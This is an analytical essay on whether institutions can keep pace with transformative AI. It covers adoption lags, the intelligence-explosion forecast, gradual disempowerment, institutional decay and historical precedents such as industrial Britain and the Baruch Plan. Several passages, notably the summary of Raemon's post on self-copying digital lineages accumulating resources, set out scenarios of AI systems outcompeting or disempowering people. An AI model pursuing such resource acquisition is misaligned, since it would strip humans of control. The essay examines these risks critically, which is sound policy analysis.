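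Much of ordinary government meets these conditions fairly well. A bad tax or exam system does visible damage, and a later government can replace it. An all-out nuclear war would fail the condition of survival outright, even if the decisions that led to it were gradual.

### What a delay costs

Speed affects the last condition most directly. If a technology's capability doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t years. If L is the response lag, the time from a credible warning to a measure that reduces the harm, the technology has grown by

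2^(L/D)

when the response arrives. With a five-year lag, it is twice as capable if it doubles every five years and 32 times as capable if it doubles every year. The five years are only an illustration, since real lags are a matter for measurement.

| Doubling time | 1-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |
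| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |

If L and D stay the same, regulators always govern a technology that is a fixed multiple more capable than the one they studied, so they do not fall further behind in relative terms. The multiple grows if the technology speeds up and the institutions do not. If capability went from doubling every five years to doubling every year, an institution that used to respond in five years would have to respond in one to keep the multiple the same.

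Harm can accumulate in the same way during the delay. Over five years, a constant harm does five years' worth of damage. If the annual rate of harm doubles every five years, the total is about seven years' worth at the starting rate, and if it doubles every year, about 45 years' worth.

That calculation assumes that harm doubles when capability does, which isn't necessarily true. A chip with a thousand times as many transistors is not a thousand times as dangerous. Danger depends on who can use a technology, what it is connected to and how well people can defend themselves, often with the same technology. Some rules also continue to work without revision, since a law against fraud applies to fraud by any method. But the calculation can also understate the problem. A system that helps with nine of the ten steps to making a weapon may do little harm until a modest improvement lets it help with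 the tenth, which makes it much more dangerous.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the difficulty in terms of AI's consequential capability and society's capacity to control it. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap between them widens. But safeguards with enough margin may remain adequate as the gap widens, and a gap that has not changed for years may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. The lag formula therefore shows how quickly knowledge about a technology goes out of date, but not whether people are in danger.

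### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have much more time to adjust to AI than such calculations suggest. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have profound effects over decades and regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

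*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. In slides with the same title as the paper, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that passes the bar exam may be useless to a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Users have to learn what the tool is good for, and firms have to reorganise their work around it, as factories had to before they could benefit fully from electricity.

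The slides report that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. Forecasts now show radiology growing for decades, though nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists outperform AI.

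These examples are good evidence that a technology can be capable without being widely used, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is being adopted now. The survey of American adults dates from August 2024. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blogger objects that it misses much business use and probably the heaviest individual users. The blogger also thinks social media and smartphones, which took off within years, are better comparisons than the personal computer. The blogger's broader argument is that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology they are adopting, so AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still change human life in ways that electricity did not.

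In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to influence the result. Even AI that improves its own design would not remove external limits. Improving a model's code, for instance, does not reform an air traffic control system that still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. They write that people should therefore not become more sympathetic to their thesis when a new model disappoints, or less so after a breakthrough.

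Their argument therefore doesn't depend on predictions about the next model, but this also makes it hard to test against events in AI research. They admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. They also don't try to predict what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, which they consider as futile as predicting computers at the start of the industrial revolution. Their case against a sudden transition is therefore stronger for the next decade or two than for 2076.

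Their safety policy follows Wildavsky's preference for resilience. Since they think nobody can predict AI's social effects, they want institutions that can react quickly, supported by a free press and fair labour markets. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning restrictions on who may have powerful AI, because they think it would make shocks more sudden. If only a few organisations have a capability, for example, everyone else gets little practice defending against it before it leaks. Narayanan also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power.

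Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI does not seem particularly hard. Of the risks they discuss, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's aims conflict disastrously with its makers', by far the most speculative, because its true probability may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 appeared to have a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until further observation resolved the uncertainty. The blogger replies that the uncertainty about AI is more like that about nuclear war, which depends on choices nobody has made yet. Astronomers could also study the asteroid without making an impact more likely, whereas people learn about advanced AI largely by building it.

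Narayanan and Kapoor kept working on the gap between models and products in 2026. In a paper with colleagues, they propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The distinction matters for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. A bank or hospital can hardly use such an agent unsupervised. They also planned to finish a book version of their argument in late 2026, for publication in 2027.

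However, unreliability restrains careful users more than reckless ones. Someone attacking a computer network can fail repeatedly and lose little. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 88%. A hospital's caution is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how soon AI could do serious harm. The argument from slow diffusion also depends on organisations remaining free to adopt AI slowly, which competition may prevent.

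### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject the assumption that people will have decades to adjust. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

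MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to accelerate while human thought and institutional schedules largely do not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to living through a century of change at the normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. With change ten times faster, an institution that takes five years to act would fall behind by fifty years' worth of change at the old pace, so learning by trial and error would be too slow.

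Their forecast rests on the growth of AI research effort. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together these allow the number of AI workers to grow 25 times a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort. They describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster, but that figure compares annual percentages. Measured by doublings, the ratio is roughly 80, which is still enormous, with AI effort doubling about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years.

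The forecast assumes that these trends continue until AI matches human researchers. The tenfold fall in cost is based partly on the price of achieving a given score on a broad test of knowledge, which is quite different from doing original research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop the growth, probably well within a decade. Including gains from better algorithms, they project that effective training compute will grow about fivefold a year over the decade, compared with at least tenfold until now.

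If AI research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, diminishing returns to research are a smaller obstacle than they look. Suppose progress rises with the square root of total effort, so that ten times the progress requires a hundred times the effort. AI effort would grow that much about a year and a half after reaching parity with human researchers. Even if the same progress required 10,000 times the effort, it would take about three years.

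Work that AI cannot speed up is a larger obstacle. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments that take as long as before, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the project's speed. To make it ten times faster, researchers would have to cut the waiting to at most a tenth of the project's original time. They may manage this in some fields by running experiments in parallel or replacing them with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or high-energy physics. A century of progress in a decade therefore seems more likely to be uneven than uniform, with some fields advancing quickly while others change little.

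Uneven progress would not necessarily be easier to manage. A new medicine has to pass clinical trials and reach patients before it does much good, while a new weapon needs only one government willing to build and use it. AI developers can use their own systems to speed up their research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. The barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe are strongest where a technology needs many cautious users, but several of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, such as an AI-enabled autocracy or a small group controlling superintelligence, may require very few users.

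MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that institutions will stay slow is also open to challenge. AI advisers could draft rules, search for loopholes and test proposals much faster than officials can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advice might help a great deal, and they recommend building the tools early and removing bureaucratic obstacles to government use. But they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. Governments can change schedules more easily than they can shorten disputes between people with conflicting interests. Lindblom relied on those disputes to expose what officials had overlooked, so a government that cuts them short becomes less able to notice mistakes.

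Their other recommendations are less drastic than the forecast might suggest. They want data centres and semiconductor production spread across democratic countries, more responsible people in charge of AI development, and early work on rules for digital beings and resources in space. Ordinary legislation and agreements between states could achieve most of this. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about when people have to act. They argue that an agreement to share power after AGI arrives is feasible only if people make it before the intelligence explosion, while nobody yet knows who would lose by it.

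## The theory that new technology weakens the institutions managing it

If a technology's capability doubles every year, a government that takes five years to respond will be regulating something 32 times as capable as what it studied. If the spread of the technology slows the response to seven years, it will be 128 times as capable. Several writers expect AI to have a similar effect, because it changes the skills and incentives that institutions rely on. If they are right, waiting for better evidence has a further drawback, because the institutions that eventually act on it will be weaker.

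### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing about these systems guarantees it. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without meaning to, because the systems need human work and thought to run. The paper argues that this unintended influence may be more important. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

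Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and she has the money mainly because she works too. American workers have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A firm that ignores what people want therefore loses both customers and staff.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues say this need partly explains public schooling and wider political rights, since governments wanted educated workers and motivated recruits. Even a dictator needs police to follow orders, and has to consider that they might refuse.

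Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. This limit was loose, and many cruel ideologies survived for a long time.

### When machines do the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over the deciding as well, leaving displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. A firm that kept people in charge would lose to rivals that put AI in charge, because companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Expectations alone could speed this up, because if students expect software to take over a profession, fewer train for it, and employers then have more reason to automate.

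In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This would count as a failure to cope if people could not reverse it. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

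People who own shares in AI companies could still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good reason not to rely on property to preserve power, but it is weaker evidence about whether property can preserve an income.

Using one system to correct another can also create new problems. Suppose AI displaces most workers, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. The payments solve the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it. If they then ask it to protect them from AI propaganda, they give the same government more control over what they read. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Ordinary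 incentives could produce all of this without a conspiracy or an AI system with hostile aims.

The argument is weakest on how completely AI must replace people before they lose influence. If AI did 90% of the work in a hospital that still couldn't open without nurses, the nurses might have more bargaining power than before. People's leverage depends on whether others can do without them, which can't be judged from their share of the work. Kulveit and colleagues list the question of when people lose critical influence as an open research problem. Slow adoption would also give people longer to find those thresholds.

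### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend relatively little on their citizens' work. These rentier states, as political scientists call them, live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues take the idea from a 1987 book on the Arab world by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. A rentier state collects little tax, so people have less reason to take part in politics. It can also use oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

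A government could come to need its citizens less even if they became no poorer. Suppose it collects 100 a year, 80 of it from people's work. If it represses them and they strike, emigrate or work less, so that their output falls by a quarter, it loses 20, or a fifth of its revenue. Now suppose it also collects 900 a year from AI profits, while people earn the same as before. The same repression still costs it 20, but that is only 2% of its new revenue of 1,000, so the threat of citizens withholding their work would deter the government much less.

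A schooling programme that costs 5 and later adds 8 to tax revenue is worth paying for whether or not the government has AI profits. The government loses its financial reason to fund the programme only if AI lowers what graduates can earn, or if money is short and spending the 5 on computing would return more. A government could therefore start ignoring protests well before it had any financial reason to neglect schools.

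Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as an illustration but don't test the comparison against data. Oil-rich countries also differ from others in their histories, neighbours and allies, so a list of oil-rich autocracies can't show that oil made them autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a windfall does less damage where voters already control public spending.

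AI revenue would also differ from oil revenue in two important ways. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff the army and the ministries, and they can disobey or join a coup. AI could do much of that work, which would remove this check on the ruler's power. But an oil state taxes what lies under its own territory, while only a few countries are home to the leading AI companies. A government elsewhere might lose its workers' taxes without gaining any AI profits to replace them. It would then be poor and still dependent on its citizens' earnings.

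### Inside courts, universities and newsrooms

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that the AI people already use is damaging civic institutions, including the rule of law, universities and a free press. The two Boston University law professors call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, not the hospitals and other organisations that put them into practice.

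Hartzog and Silbey value institutions above all for their ability to adapt without losing people's trust. One of their examples is the March of Dimes, an American charity that began by fighting polio and turned to birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded. For an organisation to change like this, its people have to notice that its old purpose no longer fits, argue about it and agree on a new one.

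According to this theory, AI weakens institutions' ability to manage it in three ways. Staff who hand skilled work to a machine lose their own skills and spend time fixing its mistakes. Automating a decision removes the points at which someone might have reflected on it or objected to it. People who turn to software instead of each other lose the relationships that let colleagues disagree in good faith.

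In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker who sees ten strange refusals in a week can ask her supervisor whether a rule is wrong. If software issues the refusals, perhaps nobody inside the office will see the pattern. That would undermine Lindblom's defence of changing policy in small steps, which relies on people noticing bad results and complaining to someone who can act.

Hendrix (2026) introduces the interview *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* by noting that the two professors do not necessarily blame misuse. Their argument concerns affordances, the uses that a thing's design encourages. A mug's design encourages people to lift it to their mouths, and the professors think AI's design encourages people to take shortcuts.

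Hartzog and Silbey also discuss a more hopeful view from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent and even more legitimate. For this to happen, they say, specific people must remain accountable, staff must be able to check whether the system works, and officials must use it only where it does not reduce the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to look after the public interest. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards are often weakened where people have strong incentives to make money or finish quickly. That is plausible for many offices, but the prediction is as much about managers and their incentives as about AI's design.

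The paper also applies one argument to language models, facial recognition and automated content moderation, which do different things. Facial recognition at a border, for example, is unlikely to make students worse at writing, as a language model might. The paper claims that using AI inside an institution immediately gives that institution a "half-life", but does not estimate how long it is. Establishing whether democracy and public trust are declining requires measurement. A reviewer for Jotwell praised the paper's focus on institutions but thought that even someone unenthusiastic about AI "may find a lot to disagree with".

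Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion is less absolute than their paper's title. Their closing warning, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), is of "institutional dissolution" if no rules limit AI's spread, so they think rules might help. But legislatures and courts would have to write and enforce those rules, and they are among the institutions that Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to weaken.

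### Competition and futures nobody chose

A country might see these dangers and still feel unable to hold back, because its rivals won't. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of competition between states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed many more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Nobody could have chosen otherwise for humanity as a whole, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

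Modern societies seem freer to make choices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers one such choice, and they have survived. But Assadi suspects this freedom may be temporary. People are now far richer than subsistence requires, so they can afford inefficient choices, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every uncompetitive practice. If growth and invention eventually slow, competition could have a stronger effect again.

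Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of three things. A world government could ban harmful but advantageous practices. States could agree to ban them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors.

Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of agreement without a government. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. However, fishers can see one another's boats, while a government may not know what a rival is training in a data centre.

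If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of the three conditions is met, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. Suppose each condition has a 40% chance of being met if the earlier ones were not. The chance that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To bring that below 1%, each condition would need a nearly 80% chance of being met. Assadi does not argue for any particular figure, and neither the argument nor the slow spread of farming shows that competition will decide the outcome by 2076.

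*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, gives a much shorter timeline. Raemon makes the optimistic assumptions that AI improves smoothly, that advanced systems are somewhat kind to people, and that defenders can stop early attempts by an AI to improve itself out of control. Raemon also assumes that nobody secures a global halt or fully solves the problem of making AI share human aims. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

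The reasoning is that digital minds can copy and modify themselves, so if even one line of them is determined to acquire resources, its descendants will tend to share that aim and end up owning more than the others. Suppose such a line starts with 1% of all resources and grows 20% a year while everyone else grows 10%. It will hold half of everything after about 53 years, without attacking anyone. There may be enough for everybody while the total is growing, but the conflict becomes serious once everything has been claimed.

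Raemon concludes that muddling through is not safe without "perfect safeguards". Something would have to stay powerful enough to stop such a line permanently, and wise enough not to stop everything else from changing. In the growth example, a rule that held every line to the same rate would keep the 1% at 1%, provided someone could enforce it. One reader added that if people could defend a region perfectly, they could lose the competition, and with it the rest of the universe, and still survive. Raemon does not claim to be very confident in the argument, and considers the optimistic assumptions unrealistic too.

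### The steam engine in 1712

One commenter on Raemon's post accepted much of this but still defended muddling through. The commenter agreed that nobody had shown how to avoid a bad future without some almost godlike power, but added that nobody had plausibly shown how to avoid it with such a power either.

The commenter asked readers to imagine someone in 1712 who sees the first industrial steam engines and wants to make sure they turn out well. That person might foresee mills, ships and trains, but not electricity, nuclear weapons or Twitter. Any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and drastic action would probably have made things worse. The commenter also feared that centralising power now would hand it to cruel and unenlightened rulers whom nobody could later remove. The commenter did not claim that muddling through would work, and supported it "only because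 I see no alternative."

Raemon largely agreed. An earlier draft had included the flat claim that there was no safe way to muddle through, but Raemon dropped it because people might plausibly muddle their way to lasting safeguards. Raemon also gave examples of plans that went wrong, including the cotton gin, which by this account was meant to make slavery less harsh but led to far more of it. Still, Raemon thought people could reason far enough ahead to rule out some actions, and that anyone who saw the first steam train and did not expect enormous change would have been badly mistaken.

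The steam engine is a good argument against detailed blueprints. It is a weaker argument against simple limits, because people could see that boilers might explode without foreseeing Twitter. They also had more than two centuries to deal with the consequences the commenter listed, and no early steam engine could have permanently stopped them from correcting mistakes. The two sides disagree about whether AI will leave people as much time and as many chances.

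### Political backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the public. He argues that every feedback loop makes matters worse in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, people lose their jobs and influence, and hardly anyone fights back.

Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance now, such as hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and strikes by writers demanding rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. He expects that some people whose livelihoods depend on the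 AI industry could defend it politically, and that those who lose out could organise against them.

Jedlička also thinks expectations about a technology can change events before it arrives. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to take away their power may instead prevent that by forcing governments to restrict it. He calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

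Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair. They do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it, and they answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also propose countermeasures, such as taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, though they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

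Timing is probably a bigger difficulty. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers would then have the most leverage while they were doing well, and the strongest reason to strike after employers had stopped needing them. A successful backlash might have to begin before most of the harm was visible. Jedlička's idea of a reaction to expected events explains how that could happen, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

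He acknowledges this limit, describing his paper as widening the range of futures to consider and accepting that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it. A backlash might lead to licences and better unemployment benefits, which would count as muddling through, or to binding global control of AI, which would count as radical social change. It might also lead to civil conflict without anyone gaining control of the technology.

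### Strong and weak institutions

Jedlička also doubts that AI will affect every country the same way. He suggests that the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can control AI deployment and public debate more tightly. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

These differences suggest that AI might widen the gap between strong and weak institutions. A well-staffed agency could meet Schmitz and Bryson's conditions and use AI to make decisions faster while keeping people accountable for them. An agency short of money might buy the same software to replace the last employees able to check it. Norway's experience with oil fits this pattern, though one country is very little evidence. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions were fragile and ineffective before AI, and that removing AI would not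 necessarily fix them. If the gap widens, repairing a weak agency before it adopts AI matters more than banning or encouraging AI in general.

Whether new technology weakens institutions depends largely on what counts as strong. A government may be very good at controlling AI companies and still not answer to its citizens, but it must do both to cope with transformative technology.

Countries with strong institutions would still have to compete with countries with weaker ones. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to preserve their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. A well-governed country could then keep its courts and elections working well but still have little say over how the most capable AI systems developed.

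## The record of industrial Britain, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

People who argue about transformative technology tend to choose historical examples that suit their arguments. Muehlhauser cited the agreement on CFCs, Jedlička the Luddites and Raemon the cotton gin. A fairer method is to decide what would make an example relevant before looking at how it turned out.

### Choosing the cases

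The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried this in 2013. It asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled past risks, and promised in advance to publish the whole correspondence. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that a useful comparison should largely share:

- The threat may arrive at a time that is hard to predict.
- The world has very little experience of it.
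- A good outcome may require difficult coordination between countries.
- Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the candidates were weak matches. Climate change will mainly hurt poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less at stake. Smallpox had been familiar for millennia, and several countries had already eliminated it before the global campaign began. The highest estimate of damage from solar storms is $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

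The financial crisis was a better match. Sinick relied mainly on one book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Senior officials had ignored warnings about excessive borrowing from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Recessions hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet those people failed to prevent this one. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI risk.

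His guess about the Cuban missile crisis was more pessimistic. The leaders involved had strong personal reasons to avoid nuclear war, yet they seem to have made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. Even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, he counted their conduct as evidence against elites handling AI well. MIRI warned readers not to take this too seriously until someone had investigated it thoroughly.

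Two shallow case studies can't support much of a conclusion. Failures also come to mind more easily than successes, because a financial crisis that regulators quietly prevent gets less attention. The list of features is more useful than the findings. The table applies the list to three larger cases, and the ratings are rough judgements.

| Feature | Industrial Britain | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer |
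|---|---|---|---|
| Timing hard to predict | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Little experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs global coordination | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Needs much work in advance | Hardly | Yes | Some |
| Leaders personally at risk | Rarely | Yes | Slightly |
| Possible global disaster | No | Yes | Yes, but slow |

Nuclear weapons come closest to AGI by this standard. Industrial Britain is a poor match for a sudden disaster, but it is the only one of the three cases where a technology changed nearly everyone's work and the balance of power between classes.

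### Wages in industrial Britain

According to Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy, rose by only 12%. The paper is named after Friedrich Engels's description of the English working class in the 1840s. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading and the average real wage did not grow. In the 60 years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

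Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later recovery with one mechanism. New machines increased the demand for capital, so the profit rate rose from around 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and built more mills and machines. Once they had built about as much as the new technology required, wages began to rise with output. If he is right, economic forces would have ended the pause even without reform, so the recovery is weak evidence that British institutions worked.

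The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this. He corrects the 46% figure to 39% and finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. The disagreement is about which prices to use. Suppose a weaver's money wage stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. The wage buys no more bread than before, but the mill owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay it. Something like this happened in Britain, because the manufactured goods that workers made fell in price faster than the things they bought. Profits rose from about 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but on Crafts's figures this gain came from landowners' share rather than workers'.

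Crafts mentions two other series in which real wages rose more, by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though he sees no good reason to prefer them. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the stagnation in wages to population growth, and Crafts calculates that such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. So workers may have done better than they would have without industry, but on the more widely used figures most of them waited two generations for a substantial improvement.

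### A century of reform

Parliament began to respond before wages recovered and continued long afterwards.

| Problem | Main laws |
|---|---|
| Factory work | 1802, apprentices in textile mills; 1819, children in cotton mills; 1833, first factory inspectors; 1847, ten-hour day for women and young people |
| Public health | 1848, local health boards; 1875, general duties on local authorities |
| The vote | 1832, 1867 and 1884, wider male franchise; 1918, nearly all men and many women; 1928, equal terms |
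| Social insurance | 1897, compensation for injuries at work; 1908, old-age pensions; 1911, health and unemployment insurance |

The early laws were weak. The 1802 Act left enforcement to unpaid visitors appointed by local magistrates, and mill owners mostly ignored it. Britain had no paid factory inspectors until 1833, 31 years later, when Parliament appointed four for the whole country and let them enter factories. Four people could not visit every mill, but they published what they found, and reformers used their reports to argue for stricter laws, which is the kind of correction Lindblom had in mind.

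Public health followed a similar course. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death among labourers' families in Manchester was 17, compared with 38 in rural Rutland. Infant deaths pulled both figures down. The Public Health Act of 1848 mostly allowed towns to improve their drains and water but didn't require them to, and Parliament didn't impose general duties until 1875. Some measures were a step backwards, such as the Poor Law of 1834, which deliberately made relief harsher so that only desperate people would enter a workhouse.

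Whether this was muddling through or radical change in small steps depends on the period considered. In 1780 landowners dominated Parliament, and only a small minority of men could vote. By 1928 every adult could vote, and the state insured workers against illness and unemployment. Few people in 1780 would have recognised such a country, and hardly anyone had planned it. Most of the laws were modest, and Parliament often passed one because an earlier one had failed. The period as a whole therefore counts as muddling through.

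The Act of 1918 is the strongest exception. It was deliberate and rapid, raising the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million at once, and it came in the last year of a world war. The Reform Act of 1832 is harder to classify. It followed riots and a constitutional crisis, and it gave Manchester and Birmingham their own MPs, but afterwards only about one in five men in England and Wales could vote.

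Britain coped, but under favourable conditions. Bad housing killed many people but didn't threaten the country's survival. Officials could count the dead and often trace the cause. Mill owners needed workers, so a strike cost them money. Britain also had no deadline. If the same changes had come ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine for the coming century, the sixty years of slow wage growth would have lasted six. Parliament took much longer than that to get from its first factory law to its first inspectors.

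The reforms also left out many of the people whom industrialization harmed. Enslaved workers in the American South grew most of the cotton for British mills until the 1860s, and they had no vote in Britain or the United States.

### The plan of 1946

Some people tried to act on nuclear weapons before the danger had fully arrived. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They argued that after that, only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year later than they had predicted.

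In January 1946 the United Nations used its first resolution to set up an Atomic Energy Commission. That March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan for it. The committee wanted an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous activities, rather than a simple ban with inspectors. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes its view that inspection and similar policing alone offered "no prospect for security". A uranium plant can supply either power stations or bombs, so under a ban an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the monopoly, any national uranium plant would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do its own research, because its staff could hardly recognise a new threat unless they were among the leading experts.

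Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. He kept most of the plan but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no country could veto in the Security Council, according to OSTI's *international control*. Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing to ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. The two countries disagreed about the order of the steps. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory first, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviets wanted the United States to disarm before anyone had a reliable way to check on other countries.

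On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

Both governments were already preparing for the talks to fail, so Baruch's stance on the veto alone does not explain the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two of its own at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Von Neumann's objection to bans fits this history well, since neither side trusted the other enough to accept a body that could punish it. Because the proposed monopoly was never tried, the failure of the talks does not show that it would have been unworkable.

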